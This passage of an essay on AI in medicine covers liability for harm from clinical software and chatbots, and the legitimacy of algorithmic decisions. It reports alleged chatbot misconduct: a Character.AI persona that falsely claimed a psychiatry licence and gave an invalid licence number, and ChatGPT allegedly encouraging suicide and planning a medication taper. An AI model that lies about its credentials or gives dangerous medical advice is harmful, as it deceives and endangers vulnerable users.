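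Suppose a program recommends insulin for the lorry driver with diabetes, and his doctor prescribes it without asking about his meals. He skips lunch, his blood sugar falls, and he crashes. According to Lawton and colleagues, he could try to sue several parties, but one claim is much easier than the others.

| Whom he could sue | What he would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, with her employer paying | Her negligence harmed him | This needs the least evidence |
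| The hospital for its own failings | It was careless, for example in training staff to use the program | He needs evidence about how the hospital works |
| The developer | The program was defective, or the developer was careless | He needs costly experts to find a fault in opaque software |
| The health care regulator | It owed him a duty of care | Courts would be slow to accept this |

The doctor may not have enough money to compensate the driver, but the hospital that employs her does. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. To get the hospital's money, however, the driver must first prove that the doctor was negligent.

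In theory, the doctor could then ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act. She would have to show that the developer was itself liable to the driver, which is the claim the driver avoided because it was so hard to prove. The developer's contract may also prevent her from seeking a contribution.

Lawton and colleagues consider whether the law might one day treat an AI system as a member of the clinical team, making whoever "employs" it legally responsible for its conduct. A judge would then have to decide whether to hold the system to the standard of a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. A developer could object that the clinician's standard is too high, but this would mean admitting that its product is worse than a doctor, which would make few hospitals want to buy it.

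Their account explains well why the doctor is the one who gets sued, but she may still win. Under English law, a doctor who makes a wrong decision usually isn't negligent if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same. This doctor might lose because she didn't ask about meals. If the program was instead wrong in a way that no doctor could have noticed, she might well win, and the driver, her patient, could get no compensation.

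### Whether the final decision-maker is rightly liable

Many people would say that the doctor should be liable because she made the decision. She uses advice from colleagues, test results and now software, and it is her job to judge whether any of these are wrong. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it.

Smith and colleagues answer that holding the clinician responsible assumes she can tell when the software is wrong, although the hospital bought it because it is supposed to notice things she can't. She is at fault whether she follows bad advice or rejects good advice. They also doubt that she is always free not to use the system. A national body may have recommended it, the hospital may have paid for it, her insurer may expect her to use it, and the patient may ask for it.

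The strength of the case for holding a doctor liable depends on the error. Smith and colleagues discuss the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A doctor who sent such a patient home on its advice would deserve some blame, since doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms are harder to blame, because even the very experienced ones got more than half of those cases wrong. Holding doctors liable for errors that most good doctors would miss won't make them much more careful, and it may just make them stop using the software.

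Smith and colleagues think a warning that outputs can be wrong removes only some of a company's responsibility, because the company can foresee that busy clinicians will miss errors anyway.

Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated, because a lawsuit harms a clinician even when her employer pays, and a company with no liability has no reason to make its system safer than profit requires. The second point is slightly overstated, since hospitals can stop buying a bad product, though they may take years to discover that it is bad.

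They want developers, clinicians and hospitals to share responsibility, with each party's share decided case by case, using criteria agreed before anyone uses the system. In the asthma case, they think both the clinician and the developer could be responsible. They don't say what the criteria should be, which is the hard part, because parties who agree in principle to share responsibility may still spend years arguing over how to divide it.

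### Pooling the risk

Insurance could avoid some of that argument. Lawton and colleagues report that Smith and Fotheringham (2020) think it unfair to focus liability only on clinicians, and proposed that clinicians and developers pay into a shared scheme to cover harm from AI. Actuaries would set the contributions according to risk.

Suppose two programs each make a million recommendations a year, and each serious injury costs £150,000. One program causes 10 injuries a year and the other causes 30 (all figures are invented). The 40 injuries cost £6 million, so a flat charge would be £3 per recommendation. A charge based on each program's record would be £1.50 for the safer program and £4.50 for the other. Under the flat charge, the safer company pays for a third of the cost of the other's injuries, and neither company saves much by improving. Pricing by risk is therefore essential to the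 proposal.

Such a pool could pay the lorry driver without a finding that his doctor was negligent, if its rules allowed this. But pricing the risk of a new system would be hard. Serious harms are rare, so an actuary could learn little from a few hundred patients without an injury. Insurers deal with similar uncertainty about new drugs and aircraft by charging more at first. Doing the same here would at least give companies a reason to collect good evidence early.

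A pool can also pay claims without anyone finding out what went wrong. If no one investigates a claim, the next patient may suffer the same error. The scheme would need to make companies hand over their records as a condition of cover.

### Changes to product liability law

Product liability lets a person injured by a defect in a product claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. England's rules come from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament based on a 1985 European directive. The European Union has since replaced that directive. The new one applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and deals with several of the problems that Lawton and colleagues find in the Act.

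| England's 1987 Act | The EU's new directive |
|---|---|
| Software supplied without hardware appears not to be a product | Software is a product, whether people install it or use it online |
| Judges look for the defect at the time of supply, so later updates don't count | A company can be liable for defects that come from updates under its control |
| The claimant must prove the defect, however opaque the software | A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but excessively hard to prove |
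| A company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | This defence normally remains |

The directive also covers medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health, which matters for chatbots. But under the directive, information as such isn't a product. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot worked properly and merely gave someone bad information. The claimant would answer that the software's purpose is to produce safe replies, and courts will have to decide.

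The new rules would help the lorry driver if he lived in France, but they don't change the law in England. In 2024, Lawton and colleagues thought Britain might need similar reforms. They also argued that existing law works better when a clinician has enough information to make a real choice, as in their alternative designs.

The United States has no equivalent national statute, and injured people mostly rely on state law. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes families using traditional legal theories to argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from avoiding liability by telling users that they aren't talking to a human, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*.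 New York's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but harmed users couldn't sue under the bill.

### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

With a consumer chatbot, there is usually no clinician to sue, so families and states have sued the developers. The developers sometimes argue that the user was responsible. The second column of this table contains allegations, not findings.

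| Case | Main allegation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI | In one case, a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot | Settled in January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania against Character Technologies | A chatbot practised medicine without a licence | Filed 1 May 2026. Pending on 18 August |
| The Raine family against OpenAI | ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old suicide instructions and encouragement | Filed August 2025. Undecided on 1 December 2026 |
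| The Habib family against OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to a 15-year-old's suicide, and nobody warned his parents | Filed October 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI | The company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm | Filed 14 October 2026 |

PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reports that the January settlements covered several lawsuits. Google, an investor in Character.AI, also settled the Florida case, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. A settlement ends a case without a verdict, so these don't establish that the chatbot caused the boy's death or that the companies broke the law.

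The Pennsylvania case concerns a chatbot character called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and claimed to have trained at Imperial College London. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said it was and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

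Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. According to Mondaq's summary, the company argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument is weaker here than it would be against someone who had played along with a story, because the investigator asked directly about a licence and the chatbot's answer contradicted the disclaimer. The state also may not need to prove that anyone relied on Emilie, because Pennsylvania's law lets it stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) described the case as still under way in August.

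Adam Raine's parents have to prove much more. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI put profit before children's safety, and that it failed to warn parents about known dangers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and attributes the harm partly or wholly to his "misuse". OpenAI says that he broke terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide, and that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11.

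The claim that OpenAI could not have foreseen this use is the weaker defence, because distressed teenagers will probably write about suicide to a chatbot that will discuss almost anything. But OpenAI published its estimate of how often such conversations occur only after Adam's death, so a court would have to ask what the company knew earlier. The argument about causation is stronger because, if Adam had been suicidal for years, his parents will need to show what ChatGPT's replies added.

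In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that separate lawsuits followed on behalf of mother and son. A federal judge let both continue, partly because whether the chatbot caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

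A California court has grouped the Raine case with others against OpenAI in San Francisco (order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Progress has been slow, and in August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

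Two lawsuits from October involve decisions that a clinician would normally make. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports the parents' claims that at about 2:10 one morning their son asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, that the chatbot knew he was 15, and that nobody told them in the 23 days before he died. If a court accepted that OpenAI had a duty to warn the parents, companies could become liable for failing to warn families as well as for what their chatbots write.

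The eight states have an easier task in one respect, because they rely on consumer protection law, under which a state can usually win by showing that a company's claims were misleading, without proving what caused a particular death. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also claim ChatGPT is a public nuisance and want courts to order changes to how it treats young users. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

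### Should liability follow control?

Most of these arguments rely on the idea that people should be liable for what they controlled. This idea explains why a doctor shouldn't be liable for a hidden software fault. It also gives a sensible reason to hold the company liable in the Emilie case, because although a user created the character, only the company could stop every character on the platform from claiming to have a medical licence.

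Leah's case is harder. Suppose her school bought the app, which alerts a counsellor only when it estimates a student's risk at 15% or higher. It puts Leah's risk at 12% and gives her only a breathing exercise, and two days later she hurts herself.

- **The developer** chose the threshold and the exercise, and it could have tested both. It has the strongest claim against it, especially if it picked 15% without studying how many crises that would miss.
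- **The school** chose the app and decided who would receive alerts. It could be liable if it never asked how often the app misses a crisis, but it had no control over how the software calculated the score.
- **The counsellor** never saw the score, so she isn't liable for ignoring it. She might be if Leah had shown obvious signs of distress in person.
- **Leah** controlled what she typed. Taken literally, the principle makes her partly liable for her own injury, much as OpenAI argues about Adam Raine. But a crisis reduces a person's control, and the company built the app for people in that state.

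Liability is less clear when several people share control. Suppose the developer lets schools choose any threshold from 5% to 20%, and Leah's school leaves it at the default of 15%. The school could have flagged Leah by lowering the threshold. If that counts as control, a developer might escape liability just by adding a settings page. A better rule would count only control that someone had the information and time to use. If the developer never told the school how many crises each setting would miss, the school had little control. The same rule would protect a counsellor who had only thirty seconds to review Leah's score, though judges would have to decide how much time and information is enough.

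The principle also doesn't settle causation. Courts usually ask whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's failure. Suppose 100 teenagers hurt themselves after an app wrongly failed to alert anyone, and alerts would have prevented 40 of the injuries. Each family can show only a 40% chance that an alert would have helped, so all 100 could lose, including the 40 whose children an alert would have protected. If alerts would have prevented 60 of the injuries, all 100 families could win, including the 40 whose children an alert wouldn't have helped. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Under a similar approach, the company would pay each family 40% of its damages in the first case and 60% in the second.

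Alerts can cause harm too. If the app had contacted a father who then beat his daughter, he would clearly be responsible for the violence. Whether the company should pay as well would depend partly on whether it gave her a safe way to name somebody else. She would be much less likely to sue than parents whose child had died, which could lead the company to set the threshold for alerts too low. If a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the app should send an alert when the chance of a crisis reaches 10%. A company that expected to pay for all the harm from missed crises but only a tenth of the harm from false alarms would save money by setting the threshold at about 1%.

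## What would make a division of authority legitimate

A court can make a company pay for an injury to Leah without deciding whether the company was entitled to choose her threshold. The second question is about legitimacy, which Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, distinguishes from whether a decision is right. We can accept a verdict of not guilty after a fair trial even if we think the defendant did it. An unelected dictator who sends food to people in a famine does the right thing, but has no right to rule them. Results still matter, because people have a reason to doubt the authority of a procedure that keeps producing terrible decisions.

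Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Nyrup asks whether people ought to accept a decision, which is more useful here than asking whether they do. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that someone is exercising power rightfully, but millions of teenagers could believe that about an app that should not be deciding anything for them.

According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it. That philosophy offers at least four accounts of legitimacy, with different requirements.

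### Four accounts

On the simplest account, Leah's app may message her mother because Leah agreed to this. Her agreement has to be informed, which is easy to overlook even in a clinic. In the Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI*, an imaginary patient, Mrs Jones, asks what a handheld skin scanner does. Her doctor replies that it analyses pictures of skin and is FDA-approved. She agrees to a biopsy without learning that the scanner's AI risk score heavily influenced the referral.

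Consent works best when the harms and benefits fall on one person. Nyrup points out that if enough people share their data, a company can train software to infer very personal facts about those who refused. One person's consent or refusal therefore can't settle whether the company can make those inferences.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. He answers that authority is a service, justified if following it helps a person act on the reasons she already has better than she would by relying on her own judgement. Owen already has good reason to avoid both a stroke and a fall, so a system that balanced those risks better than he could might have some authority over his dose. But Raz adds that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself. Alice's choice about her last months probably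 doesn't meet that condition, however accurate the software is.

A system can also pass Raz's test for some patients and fail it for others, because a program that beats doctors on average may do worse for a particular group, such as people who have just left hospital. Those patients would need a way to find this out, because Raz holds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An opaque system could still meet the condition if someone published good trial results for similar patients, but without such results even an excellent system would fail it.

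The third account looks at how people reach a decision. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed theirs, called accountability for reasonableness, for choices about which treatments a health service or insurer should pay for. As Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, puts it, a fair process is easier to agree on than principles. They set four conditions:

- Publicity: anyone can find out what the decision is and the reasons for it.
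- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as bearing on the decision, even if they would weigh them differently.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

On the fourth account, a rule is legitimate if the people who live under it have authorised it, usually through elected representatives. Colorado's law on AI in psychotherapy has this kind of backing, but a company's instructions to its chatbot do not. *Public Constitutional AI* contrasts private companies writing the principles for AI systems with the public writing them. Leah's case is also awkward for this account, because at 16 she can't vote for the legislators who write the rules on teenagers and chatbots. Most of the people who authorise those rules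 are therefore not subject to them.

### Where the accounts conflict

Suppose a hospital buys a program that detects sepsis better than its night staff can. Relying on the program for an unconscious patient probably passes Raz's test, but the arrangement fails the procedural test if the hospital never explained why it chose the program and nobody can challenge that choice. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, accuracy isn't enough and procedural fairness requires that people can explain the AI's outputs.

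*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review, quotes a reply that justice in health care never required full transparency about how medical tools work, only good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them. This seems right about a hospital's choice of a program, since the hospital can publish the trial results and its reasons for buying without revealing how the software works.

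It is less convincing when one patient disputes one output. In the Hastings Center's story, an algorithm rates Mrs Jones's follow-up imaging as low priority, and her insurer refuses to pay. She appeals and eventually reaches an agent, who tells her that the imaging is "not medically necessary" but doesn't understand how the system determined this, so she has no information she can use to challenge the decision.

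A person can consent to a division of authority that meets none of the other conditions for legitimacy. If Leah understands a screen saying that the app may contact a parent and taps "accept", she has consented. But the app may still be wrong about her more often than her counsellor is, the company may not have told anyone how it chose the threshold, and perhaps no legislature has considered the matter.

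Democratic authorisation can also conflict with fair procedure. Nyrup recounts that during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted reporting infections by name, because they had more to fear from a leak than people with other diseases did. A majority could easily have outvoted them. Nyrup doesn't think a minority's reasons must always prevail, but a fair procedure has to respond to them. Raz's test gives a different answer, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, since a vote can bind people even when an expert would have chosen better.

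The accounts suit different decisions. Consent mainly suits decisions about one person's body or private information. A threshold that affects thousands of users needs a fair procedure, because they can't each decide how counsellors spend their time. Elected lawmakers are best placed to set the outer limits, such as whether a chatbot may practise psychotherapy. Raz's test is the hardest to match to a kind of decision. It gives people a reason to rely on a good system, but Alice can accept everything the system predicts about chemotherapy and still be the one who should choose.

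### Danaher's argument against opaque systems

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that opacity threatens legitimacy even when a system works well. He uses "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them, and this reliance leaves less room for either.

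Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so very different products sit side by side. This reduces waste and gets orders out faster. The workers understand the purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software plots the route. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly hard to follow, one sensible improvement at a time. If a program chooses whom to audit for tax evasion, he thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely evaders.

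*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that accurate outcomes will look arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system acted.

Danaher doesn't want to dismantle these systems. He accepts that they can catch more tax evaders and, with careful design, might be less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer can't check a system that nobody can interpret, and if only a few experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, which he also regards as a threat. Giving each citizen a personal AI assistant might not help either. In the human-computer chess teams he describes, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

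He is writing about coercive public decisions, but Owen can turn down a renewal from Doctronic. The argument has more force when a system acts on people who didn't choose it, such as pupils whose school has bought an app that reports them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations to them. If a patient's doctor can say why she recommends surgery, and the patient can refuse, it may not matter that nobody understands how the software read the scan. But it matters if Leah can't correct a false alert because nobody can tell her what caused it. This view is better than treating all opacity as equally bad, because it focuses on the right that opacity blocks. The paper also argues that algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the way human rulers are. That makes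 little difference to Leah, because her school and the app company still have obligations to her.

Part of Danaher's worry remains even if every patient can appeal, because hospital staff who no longer understood how patients were sorted would find it hard to notice that the sorting rule needed changing.

### Whether patients are owed a justification

Muralidharan and colleagues agree that patients are owed more than accuracy, but they think patients need a justification rather than transparency. A justification gives them reasons they can assess for thinking that a treatment fits their values. In one example, an algorithm recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal, and an explanation tool shows that the algorithm gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton. Hal might reject the advice as absurd. But palliative care could still be right for him, because he loves food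 and wouldn't want to spend six extra months with nausea and mouth sores.

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program, perhaps a language model, that would write arguments for the first program's recommendation and spell out the values each argument assumes. The doctor would check the medicine and Hal would check the values. The arguments wouldn't have to match how the first program reached its answer. Some patients might feel alienated on learning about the badminton, but Muralidharan and colleagues think it would be irrational to reject good advice on those grounds, since people don't stop opposing slavery when they learn that somebody else opposes it for a bad reason.

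This works if the argument is sound, but a language model can write an attractive argument for almost anything. If the first program had recommended chemotherapy, the second might have generated an argument for Hal about six more months of dinners with his family. Doctors aren't a complete safeguard, since citations seem to have led some doctors in the dermatology trial to abandon correct answers. It would be safer for the program to make the best case for each reasonable option, so that Hal could compare them.

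Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, doubt that AI can justify ethical advice at all. They describe a case, based on a real one, in which a 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his medicine in hospital, and his distressed nurses consulted an ethicist. The ethicist explained that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can sometimes be right, but that this treatment would mean forcing him twice a day indefinitely, and could work in the long run only with his cooperation. Byrnes and Robinson think a program might have reached the same conclusion, but could have reported only that his autonomy outweighed his health, which restates the conclusion without explaining it.

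They have in mind programs that learn from cases labelled as permissible or problematic. A current language model could easily write out the ethicist's argument. Nobody could be sure that the argument had produced the model's answer, but on Muralidharan and colleagues' view that wouldn't matter.

Byrnes and Robinson also pose a dilemma. If staff follow a program's ethical advice only when they already agree with it, there is little point in asking, but if they must always follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. Yet advice can change someone's mind without binding them, as the ethicist's did. A program avoids the dilemma if it gives reasons that staff can weigh, so clinicians need justifications as much as patients do.

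### Three arrangements against the four conditions

Daniels and Sabin's conditions can help compare a law that requires therapists to approve every AI-drafted treatment plan, Utah's staged pilots, and OpenAI's policy on adult users in distress. The verdicts in the table are judgements, explained below it.

| Condition | Therapist approves every plan | Utah's pilots | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
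| Publicity | Partly passes | Mostly passes | Partly passes |
| Relevance | Passes if she has time | Mostly passes | Outsiders can't tell |
| Appeal and revision | Passes on appeal, fails on revising the software | Passes on revision, partly on appeal | Mostly fails |
| Enforcement | Passes for the therapist, mostly fails for the developer | Partly passes | Mostly fails |

**Publicity.** A therapist can tell her client why she approved his plan, but she may not know why the developer made the software favour short courses of treatment. Utah has published its agreement with Doctronic, the conditions for each stage and some early results, which is more than most patients learn about how a clinic handles refills. However, the state's medical licensing board heard about the launch from the news, and people can't influence a decision they learn about afterwards. OpenAI has described the steps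 that lead to an alert but not the threshold, so users can't tell how it weighs a missed crisis against a needless alert.

**Relevance.** A therapist can consider anything that matters to her client, but if she has only thirty seconds per plan, she may really be approving it because the queue is long. Utah's officials explained that requiring a full health record would be safer but would exclude people with no regular doctor. Fair-minded people can see that both points matter, even if they would have chosen differently. The state does less well in relying so much on concordance rather than on patients' health. OpenAI says it tolerates false alarms because it would otherwise miss people in danger. That reason is plainly relevant, but nobody outside the company can see whether revenue or fear of lawsuits also played a part.

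**Appeal and revision.** The client can argue with his therapist or find another. But if the software keeps misjudging people like him, his complaint may never reach anyone who can change it. Utah has revised its rules several times, including by dropping two drugs from the list. A patient whose renewal the AI refuses can see a doctor, but a patient whose prescription it wrongly renews has no reason to appeal, because she got what she asked for.

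OpenAI's reviewers check each case before the company alerts a trusted contact, but they act for the company. The user has to have a chance to object before the alert is sent, because a successful appeal afterwards can't make a man's sister forget reading that he may be suicidal. The company also decides when to revise its policy, and its expert council can't force a revision.

**Enforcement.** A licensing board can discipline a careless therapist, and a client can sue her. Neither remedy does much to hold the developer accountable, and the therapist's signature doesn't prove that she checked what she signed. Utah can cancel a pilot at any time, which gives the companies a strong reason to comply. But the office that negotiates the agreements also helps decide whether they are going well, so the independent review it has begun is important. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to its policy mainly by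 suing after someone has been harmed. Once California's required audits begin, they should change this somewhat for minors.

Utah does best overall, although its pilots leave less to clinicians than the therapist's law does. Removing the human approver therefore doesn't always make a decision less legitimate, though people usually assume it does. A decision that a state openly delegates to software, and can take back, can be more legitimate than one that a person at a clinic signs without explanation.

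### Bodies that could meet the conditions

Some health institutions already have committees based on the four conditions to decide what to fund. Nyrup suggests extending their work to digital tools, and says lawmakers could require similar bodies inside technology companies or regulators. A hospital's AI committee might have to decide whether a suicide-risk model should flag the top 1% of patients or the top 5%. Its members would look for a compromise that all fair-minded people could accept, vote if they still disagreed, and publish their reasons. They wouldn't need to agree on a general ranking of privacy, safety and cost.

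Other ethicists would add that everyone affected should have a say, and that a committee should correct for differences in knowledge and power among its members. Nyrup also wants members to ask whether a technology addresses the right problem. Otherwise, a school's committee could spend a year on the threshold for Leah's app when the pupils mostly need a second counsellor.

There is little evidence on how well this works for AI. *The ethical canary* reports that several national and regional bodies have used the four conditions since the late 1990s to decide what health services should provide. Researchers have also used the conditions to judge particular decisions, as in *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital*. But it was only in 2015 that *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* set out a plan to test them by auditing the groups that then bought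 local health care in England. All this work concerned health care priorities, where a committee can take months to decide and software updates don't change the treatment.

Critics cited in *The ethical canary* also argue that the relevance condition is too vague and disregards some kinds of reasons, including religious ones. Suppose parents object on religious grounds to an app that discusses sex with their 14-year-old. If the committee rules their objection irrelevant, they are unlikely to see its procedure as fair. The committee could avoid this by admitting every objection, but then the condition would exclude nothing.

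Independent evaluators could help with enforcement. They can find missed alerts by posing as teenagers in crisis, but they can't count false alerts without the company's records of ordinary conversations. They therefore need a legal right to a sample of those records, with users' identities removed. They also need funding that doesn't come from the company under review.

Danaher describes Crawford and Schultz's proposal for appeals, under which people would learn that a system has targeted them, could examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and could go to an impartial adjudicator such as a court. A court would be far too slow for Mrs Jones's scan. The Hastings Center mentions a quicker safeguard in a California law, which lets insurers use AI alone to approve a claim but not to deny one. Fewer people then need to appeal, and those who do can at least speak to someone who made the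 decision.

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly at random, who hear evidence, question experts and make a recommendation. It would be suited to deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed crisis, since no expert has special knowledge of the answer. It would be much worse at judging whether a model's error rate is accurate. A jury of adults could also overlook teenagers who would be in danger if an app alerted their parents, as a majority could have overlooked the gay activists. The jury should therefore hear from such teenagers directly.

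A youth panel with the power to block a rule would go further than Lundy's model, which requires adults to give young people's views due weight but doesn't require adults to follow them. If pupils at Leah's school blocked a new alert rule, the old rule would stay, and if there was no old rule, nobody would get an alert. The delay could harm a pupil in crisis. The panel might instead have the power to suspend a rule for two months, while the app kept offering every user a direct line to a counsellor. During that time the company would have to answer the panel's objections in writing or change the rule. If it did neither, the school could cancel the contract, and the company would find that threat harder to ignore than advice.
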